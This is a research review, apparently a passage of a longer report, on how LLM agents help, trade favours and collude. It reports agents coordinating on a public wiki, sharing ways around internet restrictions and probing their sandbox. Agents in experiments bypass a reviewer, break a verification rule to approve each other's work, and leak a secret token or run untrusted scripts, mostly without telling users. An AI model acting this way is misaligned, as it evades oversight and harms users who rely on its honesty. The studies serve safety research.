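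The investigators think the wiki agents were probably not the group that attacked Hugging Face. The agents in that July attack had hacking tasks and used an internal package store, and they started after the wiki had gone quiet. OpenAI also called the two incidents unrelated, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. But the dates don't distinguish the wiki agents from those that used the package store in May, because the first note appeared in the store on 12 May, one day after the earliest attempt to edit a public wiki that the investigators found.

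Other people soon found similar posts elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes a high-school chemistry wiki where agents had left links to help one another, and text-sharing sites with more than 100 messages about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa. By 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that much of this is unconfirmed. The German wiki is much better evidence because its operator helped the investigators recover nearly all the edits, including those on deleted pages.

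### What the agents posted

Fewer than half of the edits came from agents that ever wrote about a timed question. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 13,661 edits made under 3,099 names. Only 1,201 of the names appeared on a page about a task, and those pages received 3,807 edits, or 28% of the total. Much of the rest consisted of links. On the evening of 18 June, agents using 753 names stored links to one government data set, and none of those names ever appeared on a task page.

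Counting edits by their vocabulary gives a similar share. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) found that 4,320 edits, about 32%, contained words that agents used for messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and "urgent". Murtuza checked 132 of these edits and found at least one of the more distinctive terms in each, but this doesn't show that every edit was addressed to somebody.

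The posts about tasks included questions, answers and the order of the questions. One agent listed the states it knew of in a sequence: Massachusetts, Connecticut, Michigan and West Virginia. Others tried to coordinate during their runs, posting how much time a round allowed or making an "urgent status request for next cohort". Agents also shared ways around the restrictions on their internet access.

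Some agents investigated their environment. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes an agent called OpenAIResearchApr23 that tried to measure how long its virtual computer would keep running. It set up a program that advanced a public counter about every 1.5 seconds, so the count would stop when the computer did. The agent later corrected its measurement because the program had started late.

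A volunteer moderator deleted pages by hand, and some agents put them back. Murtuza traced 62 such edits to 53 names. On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was working in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Restoring a page would have helped later readers, but it could also have helped the agent that restored it, if it was still working on the same task.

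### Whether an answer was worth copying

The investigators write that many agents got questions that others had already answered, but they don't say how many. The agents themselves weren't sure whether others had the same questions. The one that listed four states asked any agent "ahead on the same sequence" to add the later states, and asked agents with a different sequence to say so. De Marzo and colleagues describe the usual case as a cohort, a set of runs that receive the same task at about the same time. In a cohort, a run that had reached the fourth question could tell a run still on the second which questions came next.

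Knowing the next question helped an agent even without the answer. An agent with a break of 43 and a half minutes before a 65-second time limit could start looking for the answer during the break, which gave it about 41 times as long in total. It could also check any answer that came with the question. An agent that found the note only after its 65 seconds had begun would have had to accept the answer mostly unchecked.

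The wiki had no directory of pages, and 88% of its pages were not linked from any other page, so agents found pages by guessing their names or looking at the list of recent edits. When an agent added to an existing task page for the first time, that page was among the last 100 edits 89% of the time. During the busiest week, agents made around 13,000 edits, so 100 edits took just under 80 minutes on average. So although a typical page stayed readable for about fifteen days, most of its readers were probably agents running at about the same time as its author. About a fifth of task pages had edits under five or more names.

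### Notes to oneself, gifts and requests

Agents are very unlikely to have posted their answers as reminders to themselves. A typical name was active for about two hours, roughly the length of one run. When the run ended, the system destroyed the agent's virtual computer and everything the agent had learned. The questions kept changing during the run, so an agent had little use for an answer it had already submitted. It could also save files on its own computer, so it had no obvious need to keep private notes on a public page.

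| Type of post | Use to the agent that posted it | Use to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Links or stored data | Some, if a later round needs the same source | Some, if their task uses the same source |
| Question or answer from a finished round | Almost none | High for agents behind it on the same sequence |
| Request for the next question | High if somebody answers | None, unless it includes something they lack |
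| Finding about how runs end | Some, until its own run ends | Some |

Posts about finished rounds are therefore the clearest examples of agents helping others, while lists of links are the most likely to be notes that agents wrote for themselves. Murtuza found that agents returned to pages they had already edited more often than chance would predict, and thinks this came mostly from single agents building long lists of links. The baseline was a random shuffle of 606 names, in which nearly every pair of edits on a page would come from two different agents, so any agent that edited a page twice counts towards the result. The test shows that agents worked on their own pages, but not that they seldom helped others.

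A single post could also both share information and ask for it. The agent that listed four states gave useful information to readers who were behind it. Even a completely selfish agent would have written that post, because nobody could have told which sequence it was asking about unless it named those states.

### What posting cost and what could come back

During a break, posting took a few seconds out of many minutes, so c, the loss to the agent that posted, was close to zero. Nobody has measured b, the gain to a reader. Suppose a note raises a reader's chance of answering the next question from 50% to 90%, but only one note in four matches the reader's sequence, so the average gain is ten percentage points. If posting lowers the poster's own chance by 0.1 percentage points, it meets the ordinary threshold for exchange when the poster has at least a 1% chance of getting similar help back.

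That threshold is low, but a reader that was behind could not help the writer in the same way. An agent on the second question can't tell one on the fourth what the fifth will be. The agent on the fourth needs help from one further ahead, which gains nothing by giving it. Each agent can use answers from those ahead and share its own with those behind, but a selfish agent would only do the first. Those ahead couldn't easily punish it, because any agent could read the pages and change its name.

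Agents that were behind could still have offered other help, such as links or a spare half-hour of searching, so there was probably some chance of a return during the middle rounds, but there was none after the final answer. In a post that noze quotes, an agent called SectorAgentFeb16OAI warned the others that the fifth round was probably the last and that the session "dies after answer". It told them to first post the state they had been asked about and then answer within 13 seconds.

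An agent that followed this advice spent part of its last 13 seconds writing a post for others. If that lowered its own chance of answering in time by one percentage point and raised one reader's chance of success by ten, posting was rational only if the agent valued a peer's success at least a tenth as much as its own. If five readers each gained that much, the agent needed to value each peer's success only a fiftieth as much as its own.

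The advice may have been selfish, though. If SectorAgentFeb16OAI was still in an earlier round, it would have benefited when agents ahead of it posted before they finished. A post from an agent that followed the advice would be better evidence of unselfish help, but noze doesn't report how many agents followed it.

All of this assumes that one agent's success did not hurt another. If the task was part of training, and the training rewarded each run for doing better than others with the same questions, then sharing a useful answer would also have put the agent that shared it at a disadvantage. The agents may not have known whether they were being rewarded this way.

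### Posts without reasoning

The investigators had only what the agents wrote on the wiki. OpenAI has not published the agents' reasoning, so nobody outside the company can check whether an agent that posted an answer expected something in return, cared about the reader or was following an instruction it had found on a page. According to Murtuza, the investigators report that at least one agent deliberately sacrificed its own performance to help a peer that had fallen behind. A post can show that an agent told others about such a sacrifice, but it is weak evidence that the sacrifice was deliberate. The posts also give little sign that the agents saw themselves as one group; only three used the word "swarm", according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

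De Marzo and colleagues show that much of the agents' apparent organization could arise without a shared plan. Agents tended to choose pages, names and wording in proportion to how often each appeared in what they could see. If a fifth of the recent edits were on one page, about a fifth of the agents choosing among those pages picked it. In a simulation, agents either chose a page by picking one of the last 100 edits at random or sometimes started a new page. This closely reproduced how many agents met on each page. The simulation took each agent's number of edits from the real record, so it can explain where agents posted but not why they spent time posting at all.

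The record also leaves out agents that read others' answers but posted nothing, because they left no name. These free riders would be the most useful agents for comparison, and their share of all agents could have been anything from almost none to a large majority.

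## Experiments in which the helper gets nothing back

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the wiki agents that posted answers expected anything in return. Two experiments published in 2026 gave the helper little or nothing in return, and their results seem to conflict. In one, agents bypassed a review to do favours that nobody had told them to do. In the other, the experimenters told agents to work for the group and made sure they lost nothing by sharing, but some still withheld information.

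### Favours for a partner that cannot repay them

In the coding experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, one agent needs a change to a file that only its partner may edit. The main version, FavorBench, uses small invented software projects, each with five services. Two services belong to the agents, and three belong to teams that rely on some of the same shared files but take no part in the run. The reviewer is a simple script, and requests to it also appear in a shared channel where the file's owner can see them.

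Each run has 12 tasks, and the reviewer stops responding after the first two. An agent earns ten points for each hidden test that its own work passes, and is prompted to maximize its total. Helping earns the owner no points, and its own tasks never require the partner's files. A favour counts only if the owner makes a change that the partner's task requires, not if it merely promises or approves one.

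With the reviewer silent, 58.8% of the 400 runs included at least one favour. Owners helped on 46.9% of tasks. They openly refused on only 1.4%; more often they did nothing, or approved the change in the channel but didn't make it.

Choudhury and colleagues also adapted CooperBench, a benchmark that uses feature requests from real open-source projects. A favour occurred in 95% of the CooperBench runs. The table gives the share of tasks with a favour for each model. Most models have two FavorBench figures because the experimenters varied the two opening tasks.

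| Model | FavorBench | Real projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42–60% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 89% |

Claude helped least in the invented projects and most in the real ones, so a model's rate of helping in one setting doesn't reliably predict its rate in another. Two differences may have mattered. On the real projects, an owner could help by approving a change that its partner had already written. Claude's requesters also asked the owner directly on 87% of those tasks, compared with about 55% in FavorBench. The experiment didn't test either difference separately.

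Hope of a return explains few of these favours, if any. The prompt did not tell the owner that it would never need help, and both agents owned shared files, so an owner could have done favours early on in case it needed one later. Favours should then have become rarer as task after task required nothing from the partner. In follow-up runs with GPT-6 Luna, they became more common, rising from 65% on the first task without a reviewer to between 85% and 95% from the fourth such task onwards. On the real projects, three of the models also did the tasks with no memory of earlier ones, and still helped on 45% to 71% of them.

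### What made the favours stop

The follow-up tests changed one condition at a time. All of them used GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs for each condition.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| Owner has 15 turns, requests visible in a shared channel | 86% |
| Owner has 8 turns | 43% |
| Owner has 4 turns | 0% |
| Owner has 4 turns and an instruction to help | 87% |
| Agents may ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% |
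| No shared channel | 20% |
| Agents may change only what their own task needs | 0% |

The exact percentages depend on small details. The starting figure of 86% comes from runs in which agents saw a different line of the error message after a failed test. With the original line, the rate on the same tasks was 65%. Most of the effects in the table are much larger than that 21-point difference, but the drop to 61% is only slightly larger.

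The first three rows vary the helper's cost, c. An owner with 15 turns can usually finish its own task with some to spare, so c is almost zero. With four turns, helping could leave it too few to finish. *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, from 2023, proposes judging help by whether it continues as the helper has to give up more. In its simulated world, a tall agent has to leave its best route to help a small one, and the experimenters lengthen the detour. By that standard, GPT-6 Luna's wish to help its partner, if it had one, was weak.

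The instruction complicates this reading. It was for owners to finish their own task and then always attempt the other agent's change, and it included the fact that they could do both in the same response. A response counted as one turn however many edits it contained, so even an owner with four turns could have helped without using an extra one. Owners without the instruction may have stopped because they thought their turns were scarce, not because helping would have kept them from finishing their own task.

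When the shared channel was removed, requests to the reviewer became private, so an owner learned that its partner was stuck only if the partner wrote to it directly, which happened on 38% of tasks. Owners granted about half of those requests. With the channel, they had granted about 80% of direct requests and had also done many favours for partners that had asked only the reviewer. Most of the fall in helping from 86% to 20% therefore came from owners not knowing that help was needed, though they were also less willing to help when they did know.

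Telling GPT-6 Luna agents to ask only the reviewer stopped the direct requests, but owners kept picking up requests they saw in the channel. One sentence in the prompt telling agents to change only what their own task needed ended the favours completely. Partners still asked directly on about a quarter of tasks, but owners refused or ignored every request.

Owners also did no favours in ten runs where the reviewer kept working, whereas they did favours on 54% of tasks in matching runs where it fell silent. This suggests they were responding to an unmet need and not to every request they saw. But the reviewer's answer may have reached them along with the request, leaving them nothing to do.

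### Harm to teams that were absent

Half of the FavorBench tasks without a reviewer were traps. In a trap, the obvious way of helping breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, while a more careful change helps the partner and harms nobody. In one example, the partner's service needs to fetch more items at a time. The owner can raise the shared limit from 100 to 1,000 or add a separate limit for that service. The tests that agents could run themselves did not reveal the damage.

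Across the four models, 43.7% of favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. Claude's rate was at most 1.4%, because it usually found the careful change. The other three models' rates ranged from 25% to 75%. Their rates were lower in runs that began with the reviewer rejecting harmful changes, so they seem to have learned something from the rejections.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm in runs made up entirely of traps, again with GPT-6 Luna. They compared a fine with two kinds of feedback about the previous task. Both kinds of feedback listed which of the other teams' tests had failed, with a request that agents take this into account, and the more detailed kind also identified the exact change responsible.

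| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| No fine or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Fine for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Feedback on failed tests | 82.5% | 25.5% |
| Feedback naming the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% |

Feedback reduced the harm about as much as the fine did, and owners kept helping. Much of the harm therefore probably came from not knowing about the other teams.

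The fine also tests the owner's motive. Both agents lost ten points for each failed test of an absent team. Favours still earned the owner nothing, and it could avoid any fine for them by not doing them, so an owner that cared only about points should have stopped helping. But owners helped on 70.5% of tasks, and on about 17% of all tasks they lost points by doing so. The same model had stopped helping altogether to save turns. A simple calculation of points can't explain both results. One guess is that a small turn budget made the owner finish its own task and submit before it considered anything else.

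### Free information that some agents withheld

In the other experiment, agents could help from the start without losing anything. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one model in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and budgets, and each agent starts with a different set. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and earns $10,000 for every task it completes.

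A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. Requests and replies are free and unlimited, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. Every agent is prompted to maximize the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. But each agent earns revenue only from its own tasks, so answering a request doesn't change what it earns.

The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so it completes two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents complete about 200 tasks. Scripted agents that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, slightly more because agents accumulate pieces they will need later.

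This design leaves more chance of a return than FavorBench does. The same ten agents interact for 20 rounds and remember what happened, so an agent that answers in one round may get an answer in a later one. That should have made sharing easier, because when c is zero, any chance of a return is reason enough for a selfish agent to share.

Despite this, OpenAI's o3 completed only 34 tasks on average, 17% of the optimum. The smaller o3-mini reached 50% and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro 79%. All eight models in the experiment date from 2025, so these scores describe an older generation than the one in FavorBench. Each score is a share of the optimum:

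| Model | On its own | Requests automated | Replies automated | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% |

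### Unwilling or unable

A group can score badly because its agents won't share, don't ask for the right information, or forget to submit finished tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent out every necessary request and the agents only had to reply and submit, so a low score suggests that they aren't replying. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so a low score means that the agents ask or submit badly.

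Gemini-2.5-Flash shows the second problem. It reached 86% when the system did the asking but only 26% when the system did the replying, so it shared information when asked but was bad at asking for it. o3 shows the reverse. It reached 95% when the system did the replying, so it could ask and submit almost perfectly, but it stayed at 15% when the system did the asking.

The agents' private notes about their plans support this diagnosis. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for talk of withholding, bargaining power or putting one's own tasks first. They found it in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent treated non-rival knowledge as if giving it away meant losing it: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need."

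Bargaining was a poor strategy even for a selfish o3 agent. If every agent had always answered, the group would have completed about six times as many tasks, and each agent would have earned about six times as much. Because each task takes four pieces, even moderate withholding greatly reduces how many tasks get done. The o3 agents answered 60% of requests. An agent that lacks all four pieces and has a 60% chance of getting each will get all four only 13% of the time. It can ask again, but each delay uses up a round.

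Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as unwilling, but the evidence is weaker than for o3, the only one of the three models that clearly could share and chose not to. When the system sent requests on the agents' behalf, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini's from 39% to 19%, though having less work to do should have left their scores the same or raised them. When agents sent their own requests, o3-mini answered 95% of them, and only about one in a thousand of its notes mentioned withholding. With automatic requests, it still answered 77%, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the information for, down from 95%. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests than before but still completed fewer tasks.

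### What a small payment for sharing changed

Yadav and colleagues next paid senders $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of a task's value. This gave an agent that was indifferent between sharing and withholding a reason to share. o3's average rose from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5-mini gained 75% and DeepSeek-R1 47%, while the two best sharers, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, hardly changed.

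The bonus raised the share of requests that o3 answered only from 60% to 69%, but it raised the share of ready tasks that o3 submitted from 45% to 77%. Withholding alone can't explain why an agent would fail to submit a task when it had everything it needed. With automatic replies, o3 submitted all such tasks, so dealing with other agents seems to have interfered with its own work.

It also helped to spell out the best policy in the prompt (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once). Without any bonus, o3 rose to 63 tasks and GPT-5-mini doubled its output. Of the eight models, only o3 gained more from the bonus than from the explicit instructions, which is further evidence that its main problem was motive. But the instructions nearly doubled its score, so part of the problem may have been that "cooperate" didn't specify clearly enough what to do.

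A flat bonus rewards useless pieces of information as much as useful ones. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that instead rewards each message according to how much it helps teammates identify the right option.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments found similar rates of helping: FavorBench owners granted 51% of direct requests, and o3 answered 60%. The measures aren't quite the same, because an o3 agent could receive several requests for the same piece of information, but o3 was not especially unhelpful by comparison. It is harder to explain why o3 withheld anything when sharing was free and its instructions favoured it, and why FavorBench owners often helped although their instructions sent such changes to a reviewer.

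FavorBench's runs without a shared channel showed that it mattered whether agents could see what others needed. But this doesn't explain o3's behaviour. When the system sent every request automatically, o3 had exact information about who needed what and still shared no more than before. Both results come from direct tests.

Differences between models are also well established within each experiment. But no model took part in both, so it is only a guess that newer models would share more freely in the imaginary company. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) offers some evidence that differences between models persist across experiments. Its 225 agents chose which of nine blocks to live in, and a move could benefit one agent but leave the group worse off. By default, o3-mini put itself first, while Gemini-2.5-Pro favoured the group even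 at its own expense. Gemini-2.5-Pro was also the best sharer in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues.

The same Gemini model behaved very differently in *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025). The models hardly seemed competitive in an ordinary debate, but when the prompt made the debate a competition, many began to boast and attack one another, and Gemini-2.5-Pro became the most competitive. The paper tests framing directly, though in debates rather than exchanges of information. The prompt in the imaginary company described no contest, but it showed each agent's revenue and mentioned that agents could falsify what they sent. Either detail might have encouraged o3 to see the others as rivals.

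Some models do act as if a rival's gain were their own loss, even when the rules create no such rivalry loss. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) let eight models choose how to divide points between themselves and another model, and some gave up points to reduce the other's advantage. Yadav and colleagues hid the other agents' revenues to remove the comparison. The average for o3 rose from 34 tasks to 42, but it varied so much between runs that the rise may be chance. They also hid public messages and the agents' earlier notes, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that seeing the revenues was the cause. Competitive framing is therefore a plausible but untested explanation for o3's results.

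Step-by-step reasoning may also make models more calculating. Two studies from 2025, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models cooperated less in economic games than models without explicit reasoning. But they compared different models, which may also differ in other ways. *The Memory Curse* (2026) provides a cleaner test by switching explicit reasoning on and off in the same models. Reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation by 93 percentage points in the Trust Game, the model's largest fall of the games tested. In simpler games, capable models often cooperated fully with or without reasoning.

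Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because all four FavorBench models did favours with reasoning switched on. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested refused to cooperate in one-off games whether or not they reasoned. Helping lowered the helper's score in those games, but normally doesn't in FavorBench. What the helper loses by helping may therefore matter more than whether it reasons, although nobody has varied both in one experiment.

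Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, propose that reasoning moves models towards whatever incentives the prompt states. If so, an instruction to maximize group revenue should have made a strong reasoning model share more, but o3 shared less. This result conflicts with the proposal unless the only incentive that counts is o3's own revenue, which sharing did not change.

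A pilot experiment by Downes and colleagues suggests another possibility, that agents act out the kind of situation the prompt seems to describe. The prompt described a common store of supplies that overuse could ruin, but no agent's withdrawals actually affected any other. In one condition, agents needed a minimum amount to survive, and between 22% and 32% of them, depending on the model, ran out of reserves. Some of these had taken too little, apparently because they followed a familiar story about restraint instead of working out their own payoffs.

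Something similar may have happened in the other two experiments. FavorBench resembles an office in which a colleague is stuck, and o3 may have taken the imaginary company for a market, since its notes were full of words like "leverage" and "trade". This would also explain why a sentence or two in the prompt could stop the favours or nearly double o3's output. This explanation is a guess, but it could be tested by running the same model under the same payoffs, once with a prompt that describes colleagues and once with one that describes traders.

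## Experiments in which help can be repaid

The file owners in FavorBench gained nothing from their favours. In three other experiments from 2026, an agent that helped could gain something in return: points for approving a partner's work, the solution to a stalled task, or an ally in a game. Agents usually helped in two of these experiments and sometimes in the third, but the return may not have been their reason. To find out, an experimenter has to run the same situation with and without the return.

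### Two agents that check each other's work

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang had two agents work side by side for ten episodes, with memory of all earlier episodes. In each episode, the agents did separate tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of code had a bug. They then exchanged messages, and each accepted or rejected the other's work. An agent was allowed to accept only if it had received the complete, unaltered log of how the other did the task. But a log usually had 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent could send only about 1,000 per episode. The complete log therefore never arrived, and the rule required both agents to reject every time.

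The scoring favours accepting work unseen. Both agents get ten points whenever either gives a verdict that matches the work's true quality. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, a model with public weights, which did its tasks correctly 87% of the time. Accepting work unseen therefore earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earns 1.3. After each episode, the agents see their points and a review of whether each verdict was right, and an agent that keeps the rule usually reads that its verdict was wrong.

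Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. Of their ten pairs, none colluded in the first episode, one did in the second, two in the third and six in the fourth. All ten colluded in the sixth, and almost all did in every later episode. Overall, 65% of episodes were collusive. The agents seem to have understood the rule, because they all followed it at the start.

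Other models behave similarly. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's runs with ten models, 93.6% of pairs colluded at least once. On Luo and colleagues' ten task sequences, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 did its own tasks best and colluded in 82% of episodes. A partner's good work makes colluding more tempting, because rejecting that work is more often a mistake. But competence can't explain most of the differences between models, because Gemma did its tasks slightly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

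### Returning a favour or learning from feedback

The agents have a reason to pass each other's work even without trading favours, because the two always earn the same total. An agent that accepts correct work gets its ten points at once, whatever its partner does and even if the two never meet again. In the repeated-exchange inequality, w ≥ c/b, the cost c is negative here, so accepting benefits the agent even when w is zero. Their collusion is therefore not evidence for or against reciprocity. The useful evidence is how an agent responds when its partner stops approving its work.

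Luo and colleagues paired ordinary agents with agents they had trained to follow the rule. The trained agents accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of their verdicts. The ordinary agents could see from the reviews that their partners kept rejecting good work, so any that were returning favours should have withdrawn their own approval. They still accepted work without the log in 69.0% of their verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another ordinary agent. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to 13.5 points, so a little reciprocity is possible, but most of the acceptances didn't depend on getting anything back from the partner.

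The agents' private notes suggest that they learned from the feedback instead. After each episode, an agent writes a reflection that only it can read. In the original runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. In Luo and colleagues' own runs, an agent's chance of giving in rose from 30% after the review marked one rejection as wrong to 83% after it marked three. These are correlations, and an agent may write down a decision it reached for some other reason.

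*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests this directly with a version of the game that uses only code tasks. Fifteen pairs each of GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played ten episodes without any reward, and no pair ever colluded. The other tests started from 45 pairs that did collude when there was a reward. Cahyono saved each pair's history when both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed it several times with one thing changed.

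In one of these tests, a new agent with no memory replaced one partner. If the remaining agent had been trading favours with its old partner, it had no reason to do favours for a stranger. After the reward had stopped, GPT-6 Luna accepted the newcomer's work without the log 73% of the time, and it made no difference whether Cahyono told it about the replacement. It never mentioned having a new partner in the 146 reasons it gave for its verdicts.

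The partner mattered somewhat. GPT-6 Luna's acceptance rate fell from 88% with its old partner to 73% with the newcomer, and Gemini's fell from 100% to 56%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 99%. The newcomers rejected everything, but the falls were probably not retaliation, because the agents no longer received the review that would have told them about the rejections. More likely, the newcomers' messages reminded the agents of the rule.

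When the reward continued, newcomers also got approval from the start, which gave them something to return. Gemini newcomers paired with an agent that already accepted did the same in 49% of their verdicts, compared with 22% for Gemini agents in pairs where both were new. The newcomers may have been reciprocating, or the older agents may have persuaded them. GPT-6 Luna newcomers showed no clear effect (40% against 31%), and DeepSeek newcomers accepted 79% of the time in both cases.

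In nine of the 45 pairs, collusion began with an agreement in the messages, such as a Gemini agent's proposal that both should accept if their conclusions seemed reasonable. The other 36 pairs, including all those of GPT-6 Luna, began colluding without one. The agents also weren't committed to approving each other's work regardless of its quality. When Cahyono told them that complete logs would now fit and planted faulty work, they accepted it only twice in 135 chances. Approving it would not have helped the other agent, since a wrong verdict loses both agents ten points.

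### What training changed

An obvious remedy is to penalize agents for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues show why this gets harder as agents improve. Suppose that accepting earns 1 point if the work is correct and loses 1 + λ if it is faulty, while rejecting loses 1 point if the work is correct and earns 1 if it is faulty. If a share p of all work is correct, accepting it unseen still pays better as long as

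λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

Rejecting is worthwhile only if the extra penalty λ exceeds about 11 when 87% of work is correct, or 36 when 95% is correct.

Their training method, PROVE, rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it. If the log has arrived, a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If it hasn't, rejecting earns nothing and accepting loses 1 point, even if the work turns out to be correct. Without the log, an agent therefore always does better to reject, however good its partner is. The method also rewards an agent for getting its own task right. When Luo and colleagues removed this reward, the share of tasks done correctly was about six percentage points lower after the same amount of training.

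The experimenters trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes and then tested it on ten-episode games with new tasks. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, and task success hardly changed. When agents could send longer messages and the full log arrived, the model accepted 92% of the time, as it had before training, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. Changing the message limit or rewording the rule didn't bring the collusion back.

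During these tests, the trained agents saw the same kind of feedback as before. Because they went on rejecting, the review told them they were wrong more than three times as often. They responded differently:

| After a rejection that the review marked as wrong | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes a note relaxing the rule | 78% | 32% |
| Agent accepts without the log in the next episode, if it wrote such a note | 72% | 9% |
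| Agent accepts without the log in the next episode, over all such rejections | 58% | 4% |

So the training mainly weakened the link between feedback and verdict, as one would expect if feedback caused the collusion. This result isn't conclusive, because punishing unverified acceptance would probably reduce collusion whatever its cause.

### A secret in exchange for a solution

AE Studio, a technology company, tested a trade with explicit terms. Coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service and keep a token (a kind of password) secret. A forum they shared with 24 other agents held the solution. To get it, they had to give up the token and run a setup script from a source they had no reason to trust.

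Over 181 runs, agents gave away the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, according to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*. On an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

An agent that hands over the token is supposed to get a solution immediately, so it needs to trust the forum's offer but doesn't need to expect a second meeting. Giving up the token harms the user but doesn't reduce the agent's chance of finishing the repair. An agent that cared only about its own task would therefore have given it up for even a small chance of a solution, yet agents kept the token in 85% of runs. They may have given more weight to the instruction to keep it secret than to the help offered, though some may also have distrusted the offer or found the fault without help.

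The comparison with the ordinary forum doesn't isolate the effect of offering something in return. TechRadar doesn't say whether that forum also asked for the token. If it didn't, the gap may only mean that agents are more likely to reveal a secret when asked. The 24 agents may also have added what TechRadar calls "swarm pressure". A cleaner test would keep the members and their request the same but let agents read the solution whether or not they revealed the token.

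A social media post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which agents found only notes that others had left. Of 49 agents, three (about 6%) posted the token and five (about 10%) ran the script. Both rates are lower than in the main runs, which would fit the idea that the presence of other active agents matters. But this is weak evidence, because only three agents leaked the token and the figures come from a social media post.

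The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those that faced no threat. The threat made the solution more valuable to an agent that wanted to avoid replacement (it raised b, in the terms used for repeated exchange) but didn't change what the agent had to do to get it. It also added urgency, and a model under pressure may become careless without weighing the exchange at all. These percentages cover only the script, so they don't show how the threat affected what agents did with the token.

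Most agents didn't tell their users what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, eight told their users unprompted, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Agents disclosed 15 of 117 script runs unprompted and admitted 109 when asked. These counts must cover more than the 181 runs, since 15% of 181 would be only about 27 agents giving up the token, and 24% would be only about 43 script runs.

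Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* lists the study's nine models, which came from six developers and ranged from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to several cheap models with public weights. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 runs, so its true rate of giving in is probably below about 6%. An offer that persuades one model may therefore have no effect on another. TechRadar links the differences to price, because the models that leaked most cost less to use. But it gives prices for only three models, which is too few to establish a link, and those models differ in much besides price.

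### Alliances against other players

The forum's agents had nothing to lose if a newcomer repaired its service. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studies help between rivals. Four agents play either Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, or Cleanup, in which players pick apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. The experimenters secretly offer one player a tool to share with another player of its choice. The tool is either a private message channel or a set of hints for playing as a pair. It works only if the chosen partner agrees, and either player can refuse without penalty.

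In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and says what they are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Losing a challenge brings a player closer to elimination. If two players agree not to challenge each other, each can bluff safely whenever the other plays next. They can repeat this exchange of favours many times.

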